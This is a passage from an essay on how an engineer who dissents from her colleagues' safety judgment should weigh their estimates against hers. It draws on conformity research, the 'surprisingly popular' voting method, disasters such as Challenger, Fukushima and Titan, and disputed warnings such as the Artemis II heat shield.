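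The dissenter can use these results to test her colleagues' agreement. Any who privately share her worry should find it easier to say so once she has spoken, so if she states her concern plainly and nobody joins her, the nine estimates of 1% are more likely to be sincere. Anonymous written estimates would be a better test, because some of Asch's students gave in even with an ally in the room.

Some of the students who held out against the majority came to think it was right, but kept giving their own answers because they felt obliged to report what they saw. An engineer does much the same when she reports her own 10% estimate alongside her revised one.

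### When a minority knows something the majority doesn't

The way people vote can reveal that the minority is better informed. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident.

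Prelec and colleagues also ask each person to predict how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, if the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who think it is expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know how tempting the wrong answer is, so they expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. If the average prediction is 75% yes and only 60% vote yes, "no" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 25%, so the method correctly chooses "no".

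Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The questions also covered prices of modern artworks and 80 images of skin lesions, which 25 dermatologists classified as benign or malignant.

The artworks are the closest comparison to a safety review, because expensive works are rare, as dangerous systems probably are. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time. They all knew that most works are cheap, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. Engineers who all know that most systems are safe can make the same mistake. With the surprisingly popular method, an artwork needed only about 25% of the votes to count as expensive.

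The method can recover a correct minority view if the minority knows what the majority knows and something more. It can't supply evidence that nobody has, and it may give the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading. Large majorities are also usually right. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a 90% majority (equivalent to nine engineers against one) was correct about 90% of the time, whereas a 55% majority did little better than chance. These figures depend on how they generated the questions.

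The method is also unreliable when there is a single dissenter in a group of ten. Suppose someone asks ten engineers whether the chance of failure is above 5%. Nine say no and predict that nobody will say yes. The dissenter says yes and predicts one yes vote in ten. The average prediction is 1% yes votes and the actual share is 10%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The method would favor her answer whether she had found a crack in a valve or misread a gauge.

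She can still use the idea behind it. If she could have predicted her colleagues' 1% and explained how they would reach it, she may be like the person who knows about Harrisburg. If their estimate astonished her, she has probably missed some of their reasoning. Being able to predict their answer doesn't prove her right, though, because people with mistaken theories often expect to be in the minority too.

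### Is the dissenter independent?

The dissenter should apply the same tests to the people who agree with her. Suppose two friends at other companies also put the chance of failure at 10%. If she counts all three of them as independent and her nine colleagues as 1.8 people, the average is 6.6%. But if she and her friends read the same articles and discuss them every week, the correlation between them might be 0.8. Together they would then count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.15 people, and adding the friends would raise the average only from 4.2% to about 4.5%.

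A small circle can have its own cascade. One respected member raises an alarm, two others find it plausible, and newcomers hear that everyone serious is worried. Members may think they are resisting the consensus when they are following the circle's own. The dissenter can try to trace the 10% figure back to whoever first worked it out, just as she would trace her colleagues' 1%.

She may also have gone into safety work because she already thought systems like this were dangerous, in which case her estimate may have been close to 10% before she opened the file. She can check this against her past reviews. If she gave about 10% to each of the last twenty systems, her manager learns more about her than about the twenty-first system from her latest 10%. The same applies to her colleagues, because people who think a technology is too dangerous are less likely to take a job building it. If they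 gave all twenty systems 1%, their estimate is no more informative than hers.

The dissenter may also have stopped looking for evidence that the system is safe. If Stasser and Titus are right that people mainly bring up facts that favour what they already prefer, someone who has spent six weeks preparing her case is especially likely to do so. She can't rely on feeling independent either, because all the students who gave in to the majority in Asch's experiment underestimated how often they did.

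### Questions to ask before the meeting

Most of these problems leave signs that the dissenter can look for without knowing ρ:

- Who did their own analysis? She can ask each colleague what they looked at. If eight of them relied on the ninth, she should spend the afternoon with the ninth.
- Who gave an estimate before hearing anyone else's? If nobody did, she can ask for fresh estimates in writing, with a sentence of reasons, before the next discussion. The most senior person should go last.
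- Has anyone else checked the result that worries her? She should ask one colleague to check it and be ready to tell the meeting what they found.
- Would she have reached 10% without her friends? If she can't reproduce the figure from the test data alone, some of it is probably theirs.
- What result would bring her down to 1%? If she can name a test that would, and nobody has run it, she should ask for that test. If she can't think of one, her colleagues have some reason to doubt that her estimate depends on the evidence.

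## Dissenters whose warnings were borne out

An engineer who has asked these questions and still disagrees with her colleagues may take encouragement from people who were right to give warnings before famous disasters. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura raised the danger of a tsunami at Fukushima in 2009, and the submersible pilot David Lochridge criticised the Titan in 2018. But other experts agreed with them, so she can learn less from them about holding a minority judgment than she might expect.

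### Challenger

Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second a backup for the first.

Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, already distrusted these seals. In a memo written the previous summer and reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly warned that the company could lose a flight and the launch pad if it didn't put a team on the problem at once. A Thiokol manager signed the memo to show he agreed.

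On the afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Their main evidence of the danger was the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). When Boisjoly inspected the boosters from that flight, he found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. He thought the cold was responsible, because cold rubber is hard and slow to move into place. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Tests suggested that the backup ring could be relied on only for about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. If the first ring took longer than that to seal, the backup might not seal either.

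Boisjoly's evidence had an obvious weakness, because gas had also got past the first ring on a flight at 75°F. He answered that the colder flight had much more soot, but when someone on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, pointed to two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the data weren't fully conclusive but that some of them pointed in the wrong direction.

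According to the Commission, Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful ones. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

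Boisjoly held the majority view among Thiokol's engineers, and managers overruled it. He testified that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching, although some said later that they would support the decision. The Commission's chairman described Thiokol's engineers as opposed to the flight "almost to a man". Yet people often tell this as the story of one man against a majority. Moar's *Ethical 'due process' for engineers* (2009), for example, introduces Boisjoly with the question of whether an engineer can trust his own "minority judgement".

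There was more disagreement at NASA. Hardy discussed the data with several of his advisers during the break and testified that they all read it as he did, but the Commission found that at least some Marshall engineers shared Thiokol's doubts. The officials who had the final say never heard about the argument. Some experts therefore disagreed with Boisjoly, but most of those who knew the joint best agreed with him. Their agreement was weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would have been, since they all worked from the same flight records, but it gave him a good reason to stay confident.

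In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked out what could have been learned from those records. The University of Waterloo uses the paper's introduction to teach students about the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Temperature didn't seem to matter much when only the damaged flights were considered, because some were cold and some were warm. Including the undamaged flights, which were all warm, makes the pattern clear.

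Using the full record, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. Boisjoly couldn't supply an estimate like this the night before launch, though the data for it already existed. It would have been uncertain, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, but it would have been much harder to dismiss than a description of soot.

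### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Okamura had warned of the danger 21 months earlier. He led earthquake research at a government institute and sat on an expert panel for Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was reviewing whether the country's plants could withstand a major earthquake.

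At a meeting in June 2009, he asked why nobody had considered the Jogan earthquake of 869, which had sent a huge tsunami into the same region. "I find it unacceptable," he told the panel, according to AP (2012). A representative of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, answered only that there were no records of significant damage from Jogan, especially near Fukushima, according to meeting minutes reported by DW.

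The review put off dealing with Okamura's point and never refuted it. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International shows that in July 2009 NISA called for "appropriate responses" based on the results of research into the Jogan tsunami. Over the next two months, TEPCO used newer data on the sea floor and tides to raise the plant's tsunami defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. It then spent the winter looking for sediment that the Jogan tsunami might have left. In January 2011, a paper on the results reported none in southern Fukushima prefecture.

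TEPCO had reasons for waiting. It had already announced that it would cover tsunamis in the review's final report, and the 2009 meetings were about an interim one. One of its trial calculations in 2008 had produced a wave of 15.7 metres, but TEPCO describes these calculations as hypothetical because experts hadn't yet agreed how to model a tsunami starting off Fukushima. In June 2009, the month Okamura spoke, it asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to work on such a model. A TEPCO spokesman also said that another scientist, Kenji Satake, had concluded that more surveys were needed before applying the Jogan findings to the plant.

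Waiting for better data, though sometimes sensible, left the plant exposed. The researcher Yuichi Namegaya had found in 2010 that a full reassessment of the region's tsunami risk would take another two or three years. He told AP that the danger was already clear and that the extra time was needed to measure it. TEPCO and NISA met to discuss the Jogan research on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The regulator who called the meeting remembered it as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

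Okamura was outnumbered in 2009, but mostly by people who knew less about tsunamis than he did. Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011) quotes a Washington Post report that none of the seven panel members assigned to Daiichi was a tsunami expert, although the group met 22 times. They weren't his epistemic peers on this question, so he had little reason to give their lack of concern much weight. Satake and Namegaya were much closer to his peers, but they thought the size of the threat needed more study, not that the plant was safe.

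The disaster was the kind he had warned about, but larger. Japan Press Weekly (2011) gives the Jogan earthquake a magnitude of 8.3, and a magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about eleven times as much energy. Even if TEPCO had built defences against an exact repeat of Jogan, it might still have lost the plant, although higher walls or better-protected generators could have reduced the damage.

### Titan

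The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. OceanGate, the company that built and ran it, had made the hull from carbon fibre, and no recognised organisation had inspected or certified it.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes Lochridge's objections in detail, although it refers to him only by his job title. He was OceanGate's director of marine operations, and in December 2017 he began inspecting the new submersible before his team took it over from the engineers. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report that listed 26 components needing correction or further attention, and said nobody should use the vessel in trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day he met Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, and argued for more testing of the hull. He particularly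 opposed Rush's plan to test it at the depth of the Titanic with people on board. OceanGate fired him four days after the meeting.

Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, that the company had punished him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him. OSHA had a large backlog and never began its investigation, and its email to the Coast Guard about the case never reached the right person. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018, partly because of the strain of the legal battle. The Coast Guard thinks that if the government had stepped in then, OceanGate might have followed the regulations or given up its Titanic trips.

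At OceanGate, the director of engineering was often hostile to Lochridge's concerns, but Lochridge's view was common in the wider industry. In 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practices. The signers weren't fully independent of one another, since the letter grew out of conversations at a conference, but they had long experience of deep-sea diving and no stake in OceanGate's schedule. In spring 2019, OceanGate's director of engineering also refused to approve a trip to the Titanic because the hull seemed to be flexing too much, and the company fired him that July.

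The hull Lochridge inspected isn't the one that imploded, so it is harder to say whether the disaster was the one he predicted. OceanGate lowered the first hull to 4,000 metres without a crew in June 2018. Rush then took it to 3,939 metres alone in December, and to 3,760 metres with three other people the following April. Nobody was hurt on these dives, so the accident Lochridge feared most didn't happen. But a passenger on the April dive heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. In May, a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate eventually replaced the hull with another one made of carbon fibre.

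The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the second hull. Its *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated at the end of dive 80. Something else damaged the hull after dive 82, and it buckled on dive 88. OceanGate's sensors recorded strain and noise in the hull, but the company misread the data and kept diving.

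Lochridge couldn't have predicted this sequence in 2018. But the NTSB's main finding was that OceanGate's engineering process had never established how strong or durable the hull was, which is very close to his complaint that the company hadn't tested it enough. The Coast Guard also named the firing of senior staff as one of the causes, because it discouraged others from raising safety concerns. Lochridge was right about how OceanGate worked, and it worked in much the same way when it built the second hull.

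### Why the Challenger launch looked normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why warnings didn't stop the launch. She argued that the people at NASA and Thiokol hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They had found O-ring damage on earlier flights, studied it, decided that the seals had enough margin, and flown again. Each safe return made that amount of damage seem normal, so slightly more damage on a later flight seemed acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

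Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. After gas eroded a backup ring in 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. His project didn't classify the erosion as an anomaly, so senior officials never received the reports that an anomaly would have triggered. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night included his reasons for continuing to fly in warmer weather. The Commission described managers who at first didn't recognise the problem, then didn't fix it, and finally accepted the risk.

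Vaughan's theory explains those years better than it explains the final evening. She argued that the evening also followed normal engineering custom, because NASA expected numbers and Thiokol's engineers had mostly observations. That fits the demand for Boisjoly to quantify his concern. But Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, whereas that night it felt it had to prove that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, because five of the seals didn't fail even on the day of the accident.

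The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position under pressure from Marshall, to accommodate a major customer. This finding and Vaughan's account are more compatible than they may seem. Years of seal damage judged acceptable can explain why Mulloy honestly thought the seals would work, and commercial pressure can explain why Thiokol's managers stopped arguing with him.

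If Vaughan is right, a dissenter's colleagues may be calm because of decisions they made years ago. Suppose the nine engineers in the invented example say 1% because the last twenty systems had the same flaw and worked. That record is evidence the dissenter shouldn't ignore, but she should ask whether the new system will run under the same conditions as the old ones. Challenger's managers could point to 24 successful flights, but none had launched in weather that cold.

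### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It can make a dissenter look wiser than she was, and the people who disagreed with her look more foolish than they were.

If the 13% estimate of the risk of disaster is about right, Challenger had roughly an 87% chance of surviving its launch. Boisjoly's objection would have been just as sound if the shuttle had survived, but Mulloy could have cited a 25th successful flight as evidence against the next warning about cold.

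The Challenger accident was some evidence that Boisjoly was right. Suppose that before the launch, someone had thought there was a 50% chance that the cold raised the risk of failure from 2% to 13%, and a 50% chance that it made no difference. After the accident, she should have been 87% confident that the cold raised the risk. If Challenger had flown safely, her confidence should have fallen only to 47%, although many people would have treated the flight as proof that Boisjoly was wrong.

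Okamura's warning was even less likely to come true while people still remembered it. By 2009, about 1,140 years had passed since the Jogan tsunami. If such a tsunami occurs about once every 1,140 years, the chance of one in the next 21 months was only about 0.15%, and the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life was about 3.5%. These figures are crude because they rest on a single interval. Still, most people who correctly warn of a danger this rare will retire before it occurs. If no tsunami had come, the sediment survey of January 2011 might have seemed to settle the question in TEPCO's favour.

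Hindsight also affects what people say about disasters. The parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima found that the direct causes "were all foreseeable", as quoted in Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. That may be true, but "foreseeable" can mean that someone had raised the possibility, or that a reasonable person would have thought it likely enough to act on. The second is much harder to show. International House of Japan (2026) cites advice from the US nuclear industry that companies should challenge their assumptions. The advice is good, but a plant depends on thousands of assumptions, and it is far easier to tell which one should have been challenged after it has failed.

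Dissenters' memories can change too. At a hearing in 2024, Lochridge testified that it was "inevitable something was going to happen" to Titan.

 

Michigan Public (2025) reported that remark, and The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying, "I knew that hull would fail." He may well have been that certain in 2018, but he said these things after five people had died, so his January 2018 inspection report is better evidence of what he believed at the time. The same goes for Boisjoly's memo and the minutes of Okamura's meeting. A dissenter who wants people to judge her fairly later should write down what she expects to fail, how likely she thinks it is, and what would change her mind.

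### What the three warnings have in common

Boisjoly, Okamura and Lochridge all pointed to something others could check. Boisjoly had soot and photographs, Okamura had a known earthquake, and Lochridge had a list of components. All three worried about conditions that nobody had properly tested, such as a launch in freezing weather or repeated dives in a carbon-fibre hull. Each had support from other specialists and faced an organisation that would have lost time or money by agreeing with him.

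These cases are a poor basis for a checklist for recognising a good warning, because they are famous for having gone wrong. A presidential commission investigated the loss of a shuttle, and the loss of a submersible was studied for two years. Safe trips don't get that scrutiny, so engineers whose fears came to nothing rarely have their memos published, even if they also had photographs, allies and impatient managers.

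To tell whether a feature is a sign of a correct warning, one also has to know how often it appears in false alarms. Suppose 90% of correct warnings come with physical evidence. If 90% of false alarms do too, having such evidence doesn't make a warning more likely to be right. If only 30% of false alarms do, having it triples the odds that the warning is right. The three cases include no false alarms, so they can't show which figure is closer to the truth, but some warnings that never came true did have the same features.

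## Warnings that were not borne out, and how often dissenters are right

Like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, Vince Weldon, Robert Pollard and Charles Camarda had long experience, specific technical objections and some colleagues who agreed with them. Weldon warned in 2007 that the Boeing 787 would be unusually dangerous in a crash. Pollard resigned from the NRC in 1976 over the Indian Point reactors near New York. Camarda argued in 2026 that NASA shouldn't rely on the Artemis II heat shield to bring astronauts home. No disaster has clearly proved any of them right. Judging whether they were wrong requires knowing who disagreed with them and what has happened since.

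### Vince Weldon and the Boeing 787

Boeing made the fuselage of the 787 from carbon-fibre composite instead of aluminium. Weldon had worked for the company for 46 years and had been a senior engineer in its research unit. He argued that the composite could shatter in a crash landing, leaving holes that would let fire and toxic smoke into the cabin (Australian Aviation, 2007). He made these claims in a letter to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then on the journalist Dan Rather's television programme. He thought Boeing was rushing the aircraft into service before anyone understood how it would behave in a crash.

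Weldon said Boeing had fired him for raising his concerns internally. Boeing told the workplace safety agency OSHA that it had fired him for threatening a supervisor. OSHA refused him whistleblower status, largely because the 787's design broke no FAA rule.

Weldon comes closest of the three to holding a minority safety judgment. The industry had already decided that composites were as safe as aluminium, and FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing engineer's warning at odds with consensus* quotes a critic who put him "completely off the mainstream of the expert community". But he wasn't quite alone. Rather had e-mails from Weldon's peers, and AviationPros' *Fired engineer calls 787's plastic fuselage unsafe* reports Rather saying that some people still at Boeing shared the concerns. Rather also said his programme didn't try to determine who was right.

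The best technical reply was that aluminium fuselages also tend to break open in major crashes with fire. This weakens the point about holes, because the question is whether the 787 is worse than the aircraft it replaced, but it doesn't address the smoke.

Weldon's warning about the 787 is better described as untested than as false. He claimed that composite would do worse than aluminium in a crash that people might survive, so the 787's safe landings since airlines began flying it in 2011 are almost irrelevant. The crash of an Air India 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed all but one of the people on board, is a poor test of his claim because the aircraft came down among buildings just after take-off, loaded with fuel.

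### Robert Pollard and Indian Point

Pollard was an electrical engineer who coordinated the NRC staff's licensing review of Indian Point. On 13 January 1976, he handed his resignation to his supervisor. According to an NRC announcement, the agency's chairman learned of the resignation a few minutes later from the CBS journalist Mike Wallace, who was interviewing the chairman on film.

Pollard charged that the plants were unsafe in design and construction, and that an accident could kill large numbers of people. CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) also quotes him as saying he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the perils of the national nuclear power programme. The list of safety problems in his own account, *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976), begins with the rules for closing off piping in an accident. He also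 complained that NRC managers disregarded the views of individual staff.

Three engineers who had just quit General Electric shared Pollard's worries about nuclear power. *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, by the campaigner Ralph Nader, describes how Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy invited all four to testify. The plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, and some government scientists disagreed with them. By the end of March, the NRC (1976) had told a congressman that its commissioners and staff had investigated the allegations in great detail. That is some evidence against Pollard, but the agency was judging a complaint about itself.

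In Time's *Weighing the Evidence*, Pollard calls Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen", and Consolidated Edison's chairman, Charles Luce, answers that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. The plant had no catastrophic accident before its last reactor closed in 2021.

How well Pollard's warning held up depends partly on which of his claims one considers. Indian Point had no serious accident in the 45 years after his warning, but he also warned about nuclear power in the United States more broadly, and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident only three years later. When a dissenter makes both a narrow claim and a broad one, admirers and critics can each pick the one that suits them.

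### Charles Camarda and Artemis II

The Orion spacecraft's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, the shield lost chunks of charred material that engineers had expected it to keep.

NASA traced the damage to the capsule's reentry path. Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose, and dipped again. Between the dips, heat built up inside the Avcoat and produced gas. The material wasn't permeable enough to let the gas out, so the pressure cracked it. Ground tests hadn't revealed this because they used much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight.

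NASA had fitted the Artemis II heat shield before Artemis I flew, and couldn't replace it without largely rebuilding the capsule. So it kept the shield and changed the route, bringing Orion down more steeply so that it spent less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Jacobs reports in *NASA will fly Artemis II with the same Orion heat shield* that both NASA's engineering and safety centre and an independent review team agreed with the diagnosis of the cracking.

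Camarda objected that NASA didn't understand the root cause and so couldn't predict what the heat shield would do on a new route. He was an expert on heat shields who had been a NASA research scientist for two decades before he became an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster. In a statement quoted on the blog Behind the Black, he complained that NASA's tool for predicting cracks wasn't based on physics and relied on estimates of permeability that varied more than a thousandfold.

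Other experts looked at the same problem and disagreed with Camarda. Wattles (2026), in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*, describes a group of former NASA employees who shared his view, but also quotes Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team. Olivas called it "a deviant heat shield" that NASA wouldn't have chosen, but still thought the agency had the problem under control. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, made the agency's heat shield experts available to both men at a meeting of more than three hours. Isaacman opened the meeting by making clear that he accepted the decision to fly, which can discourage people from voicing doubts.

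Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Fortune (2026), under the heading "It paid off", recalled that Camarda had described the plan as "playing Russian roulette". Gizmodo concluded that the heat shield had clearly done its job, whatever the inspection might find.

### How little one safe use tells

If Camarda's comparison to Russian roulette had been literally right, a safe landing would still have been by far the most likely result, because a player with one bullet in six chambers survives 83% of the time. Pope, another critic of the flight, told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, as it did, and put the chance of heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50.

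The invented example of the ten engineers shows how much a safe outcome should change someone's mind. Suppose a manager gives even odds to the dissenter's view, that the system fails in 10% of uses, and to the majority's, that it fails in 1%. Then somebody uses it once and it works. The dissenter's view gave this a probability of 0.90, and the majority's gave it 0.99. The manager's credence in the dissenter's figure should become:

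- 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 47.6%

Suppose the dissenter and the majority are equally likely to be right, and that the chance of a safe use is 90% if the dissenter is right and 99% if the majority is. One safe use then lowers the probability that the dissenter is right from 50% to about 48%. Each safe use multiplies the odds in the majority's favour by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, so it takes 25 safe uses for the odds against the dissenter to pass ten to one (1.1 to the power of 25 is about 10.8).

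| Safe uses in a row | Credence that the dissenter's 10% is right | Chance of such a run if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 48% | 90% |
| 5 | 38% | 59% |
| 10 | 28% | 35% |
| 25 | 8% | 7% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% |

But a failure multiplies the odds that the dissenter is right by ten, which offsets the evidence from about 24 safe uses. The calculation also assumes that every use is alike. If the fault gets worse with wear, as it did in Titan's hull, the early successes are even weaker evidence against the dissenter.

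If an accident is very rare, even decades without one may not be enough to show that a warning was wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner, cites an official 1975 study that put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. After Pollard resigned, Indian Point's two reactors ran for a combined total of almost 90 reactor-years. If the higher figure was correct for Indian Point, the plant had a 70% chance of getting through that period without such an accident. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 41% probability after that record. Luce's argument was weaker still, because it rested on only twelve years.

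A safe record can rule out a large risk. For example, 90 reactor-years without an accident would have refuted a claim that each reactor had a 10% chance of an accident every year. But safety disputes between competent engineers are usually about risks too small for the record to confirm or rule out.

### What the inspection adds

The condition of the shield is much better evidence about Camarda's objection than the crew's survival is. Soon after the landing, NASA said that char loss was much lower than on Artemis I, in both the number of spots and their size. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis confirmed the shield had performed as expected. Engineers found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that NASA credited the change of route.

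NASA had said in advance that the new route would reduce the damage, and it did. This is evidence that NASA understood the cause, but how strong the evidence is remains a matter of judgment, because a steeper and shorter re-entry might have helped for other reasons too. Suppose such a large drop was four times as likely if NASA understood the cause as if it didn't. Then someone who started at even odds should now be 80% confident that NASA understood it. In the example of the ten engineers, it would take about 15 safe uses to shift the odds that far.

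So Camarda's main technical claim looks weaker than it did in March, but it has not been ruled out. NASA is still cutting samples from the shield and comparing laser scans with its predictions, and no other body has reported on the inspection. The agency has changed the design for Artemis III and later flights to make the Avcoat more uniform and more permeable. According to Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield*, Isaacman told an interviewer that flying with a known flaw on an altered route was "not the right way to do things long term".

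The redesign also means that there will never be 25 flights with the old shield, so anyone estimating whether its chance of failure was one in 20 or one in 2,000 will have to rely on the samples and the models.

An engineer whose feared accident doesn't happen should therefore ask to inspect the hardware. If she predicted worn seals, finding them like new is evidence against her theory, while finding them half gone is evidence against her colleagues' view. They couldn't learn this from the safe use alone.

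### Warnings that people acted on

A correct warning can also look false because people acted on it. If engineers fix the fault a dissenter pointed to, and this cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, the system will probably work, and her critics may then say it was fine all along. But if the chance of failure would also have been 1% had she been wrong, a safe outcome is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of her.

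Hansen and Tickner describe an example from food safety. In the 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites used to cure bacon and ham could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. US regulators decided against a ban because nitrites also prevent botulism. Instead, they made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of the compounds, and nitrite residues in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level. Two later writers listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares, but Hansen and Tickner think the case looks more like good risk management.

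The computer date problem known as Y2K is harder to judge. Organisations spent heavily on repairs before January 2000 and little went wrong, but that could be because the repairs worked or because most of them were unnecessary. One way to find out is to compare organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that didn't.

Occasionally an event shows whether a precaution was needed. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* of a work on ignored warnings notes that, before the 2011 tsunami, somebody in Japan got a nuclear site properly protected. The tsunami showed that the protection was worth having. If it had not come, the owners would have had an expensive defence that was never used, and the person who argued for it might have been remembered as an alarmist.

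It is hard to work out how often dissenters are right. A correct warning may end in a famous disaster if it is ignored, but if it is heeded, it tends to be counted as a false alarm. The only way to tell heeded correct warnings from false alarms is to check what repair crews found.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to act against dangers that don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such false alarms to find out how often this had happened.

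The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a handful of books by critics of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies. If there were none, they used reviews by national bodies or, as a last resort, journal articles.

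To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have taken regulatory action against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. The list of cases in Hansen and Tickner's later chapter divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
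| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, the effect of irradiated food on consumers, and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. Hansen and colleagues conclude that fear of false alarms is not a good reason to avoid precaution.

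Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counted many risks as real without evidence of harm. For example, he says it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, the study may have found few false alarms because its criteria could hardly detect them.

Some of the verdicts seem generous. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests. A critic could accept both findings and still say that the warnings of the 1980s were exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they think the number of clear false alarms would still be small.

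The study's count of four false alarms among 88 warnings, or 5%, leaves out warnings that were or may have been false. Another 32 cases are undecided. The 11 alarms without regulation include the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies contradict. That claim is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is excluded from the four only because no government acted on it. If all the undecided and unregulated cases were false, the total would rise to 47, or 53%. The study also covers only warnings that somebody had already called false, so even a perfect classification wouldn't give the error rate for warnings in general.

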